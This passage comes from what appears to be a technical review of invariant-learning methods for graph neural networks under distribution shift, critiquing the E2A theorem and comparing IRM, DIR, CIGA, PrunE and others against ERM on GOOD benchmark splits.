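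The theory behind E2A is less convincing than its results. Its theorem states that energy always falls as the distance to a change of prediction grows. But adding 5 to every class score lowers the energy by 5 without changing any prediction, so that distance stays the same. The theorem can therefore hold only under some further restriction on the scores. The gain over ERM may come simply from training on varied, labelled vectors. To test this, one could fine-tune ERM for the same number of steps on vectors from the same generator without raising their energy.

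Simple graph statistics are a control that is easier to run. In Chen and colleagues' size-shift comparison, a kernel that only counts small subgraphs had a correlation of 0.29 on PROTEINS, above ERM's 0.22 and close to CIGAv2's 0.31. Its correlation was zero on NCI109 and DD, so it cannot replace a GNN. But when a method beats ERM on one dataset and counting subgraphs does nearly as well, the result is poor evidence that the method found a cause.

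### Replies from the defenders of invariant learning

Some of the failures are weak evidence against the methods, because the methods were tested without the environment information they need. IRM and VREx compare environments, but Chen and colleagues ran both on random groups of graphs, which they acknowledge are little more than ordinary training batches. Their scores therefore don't measure how well the penalties use environment information. Gui and colleagues did supply environments in GOOD, and they argue that no model can be expected to handle a shift it has no information about. IRM still beat ERM on only eight of the 20 splits, which they take as a sign of how difficult invariant prediction is with nonlinear networks.

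A second reply is that many splits violate the methods' assumptions. GOOD's covariate splits contain no deliberate shortcut for a penalty to remove, and the shortcut in its concept splits is about equally strong in every training environment. GOOD-ZINC, the solubility dataset, suits subgraph extraction poorly because every part of a molecule can contribute to the answer. Under a covariate shift in scaffold, DIR's error was 0.65, compared with 0.20 for ERM. DIR's error was already three times ERM's on familiar molecules (0.38 against 0.12), so most of the gap is not due to the shift. These explanations are fair, but they also limit what can be claimed for the methods, since a drug company can't choose the shift it will face.

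The third reply is that some gains under concept shift are large and real. These are the scores on two concept splits, from GOOD for DIR and from PrunE's comparison for the others:

| Method | GOOD-HIV, size | GOOD-Motif, base |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 | 81.4 |
| IRM | 59.9 | 80.7 |
| VREx | 60.2 | 81.6 |
| GSAT | 56.8 | 76.1 |
| GREA | 60.1 | 78.3 |
| DIR | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| CIGA | 73.6 | 81.7 |
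| AIA | 74.2 | 82.5 |
| PrunE | 79.5 | 90.3 |

On GOOD-HIV, four methods beat ERM by at least nine points, while ERM's standard deviation is 2.5. DIR closes 53% of the gap between ERM and the random-split score of 80.9, and PrunE closes 92%. The test molecules have sizes seen in training and only the link between size and label has changed, so the training set contains the information needed for a good prediction, as it does for coloured digits.

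The results in the same table are hard to attribute to any one principle. GREA recombines graphs much as DIR does but scores 12.5 points lower on GOOD-HIV. DIR does very well there but scores nine points below ERM on the GOOD-Motif split, where CIGA and AIA lead ERM by about one point or less. Only PrunE clearly leads ERM on both.
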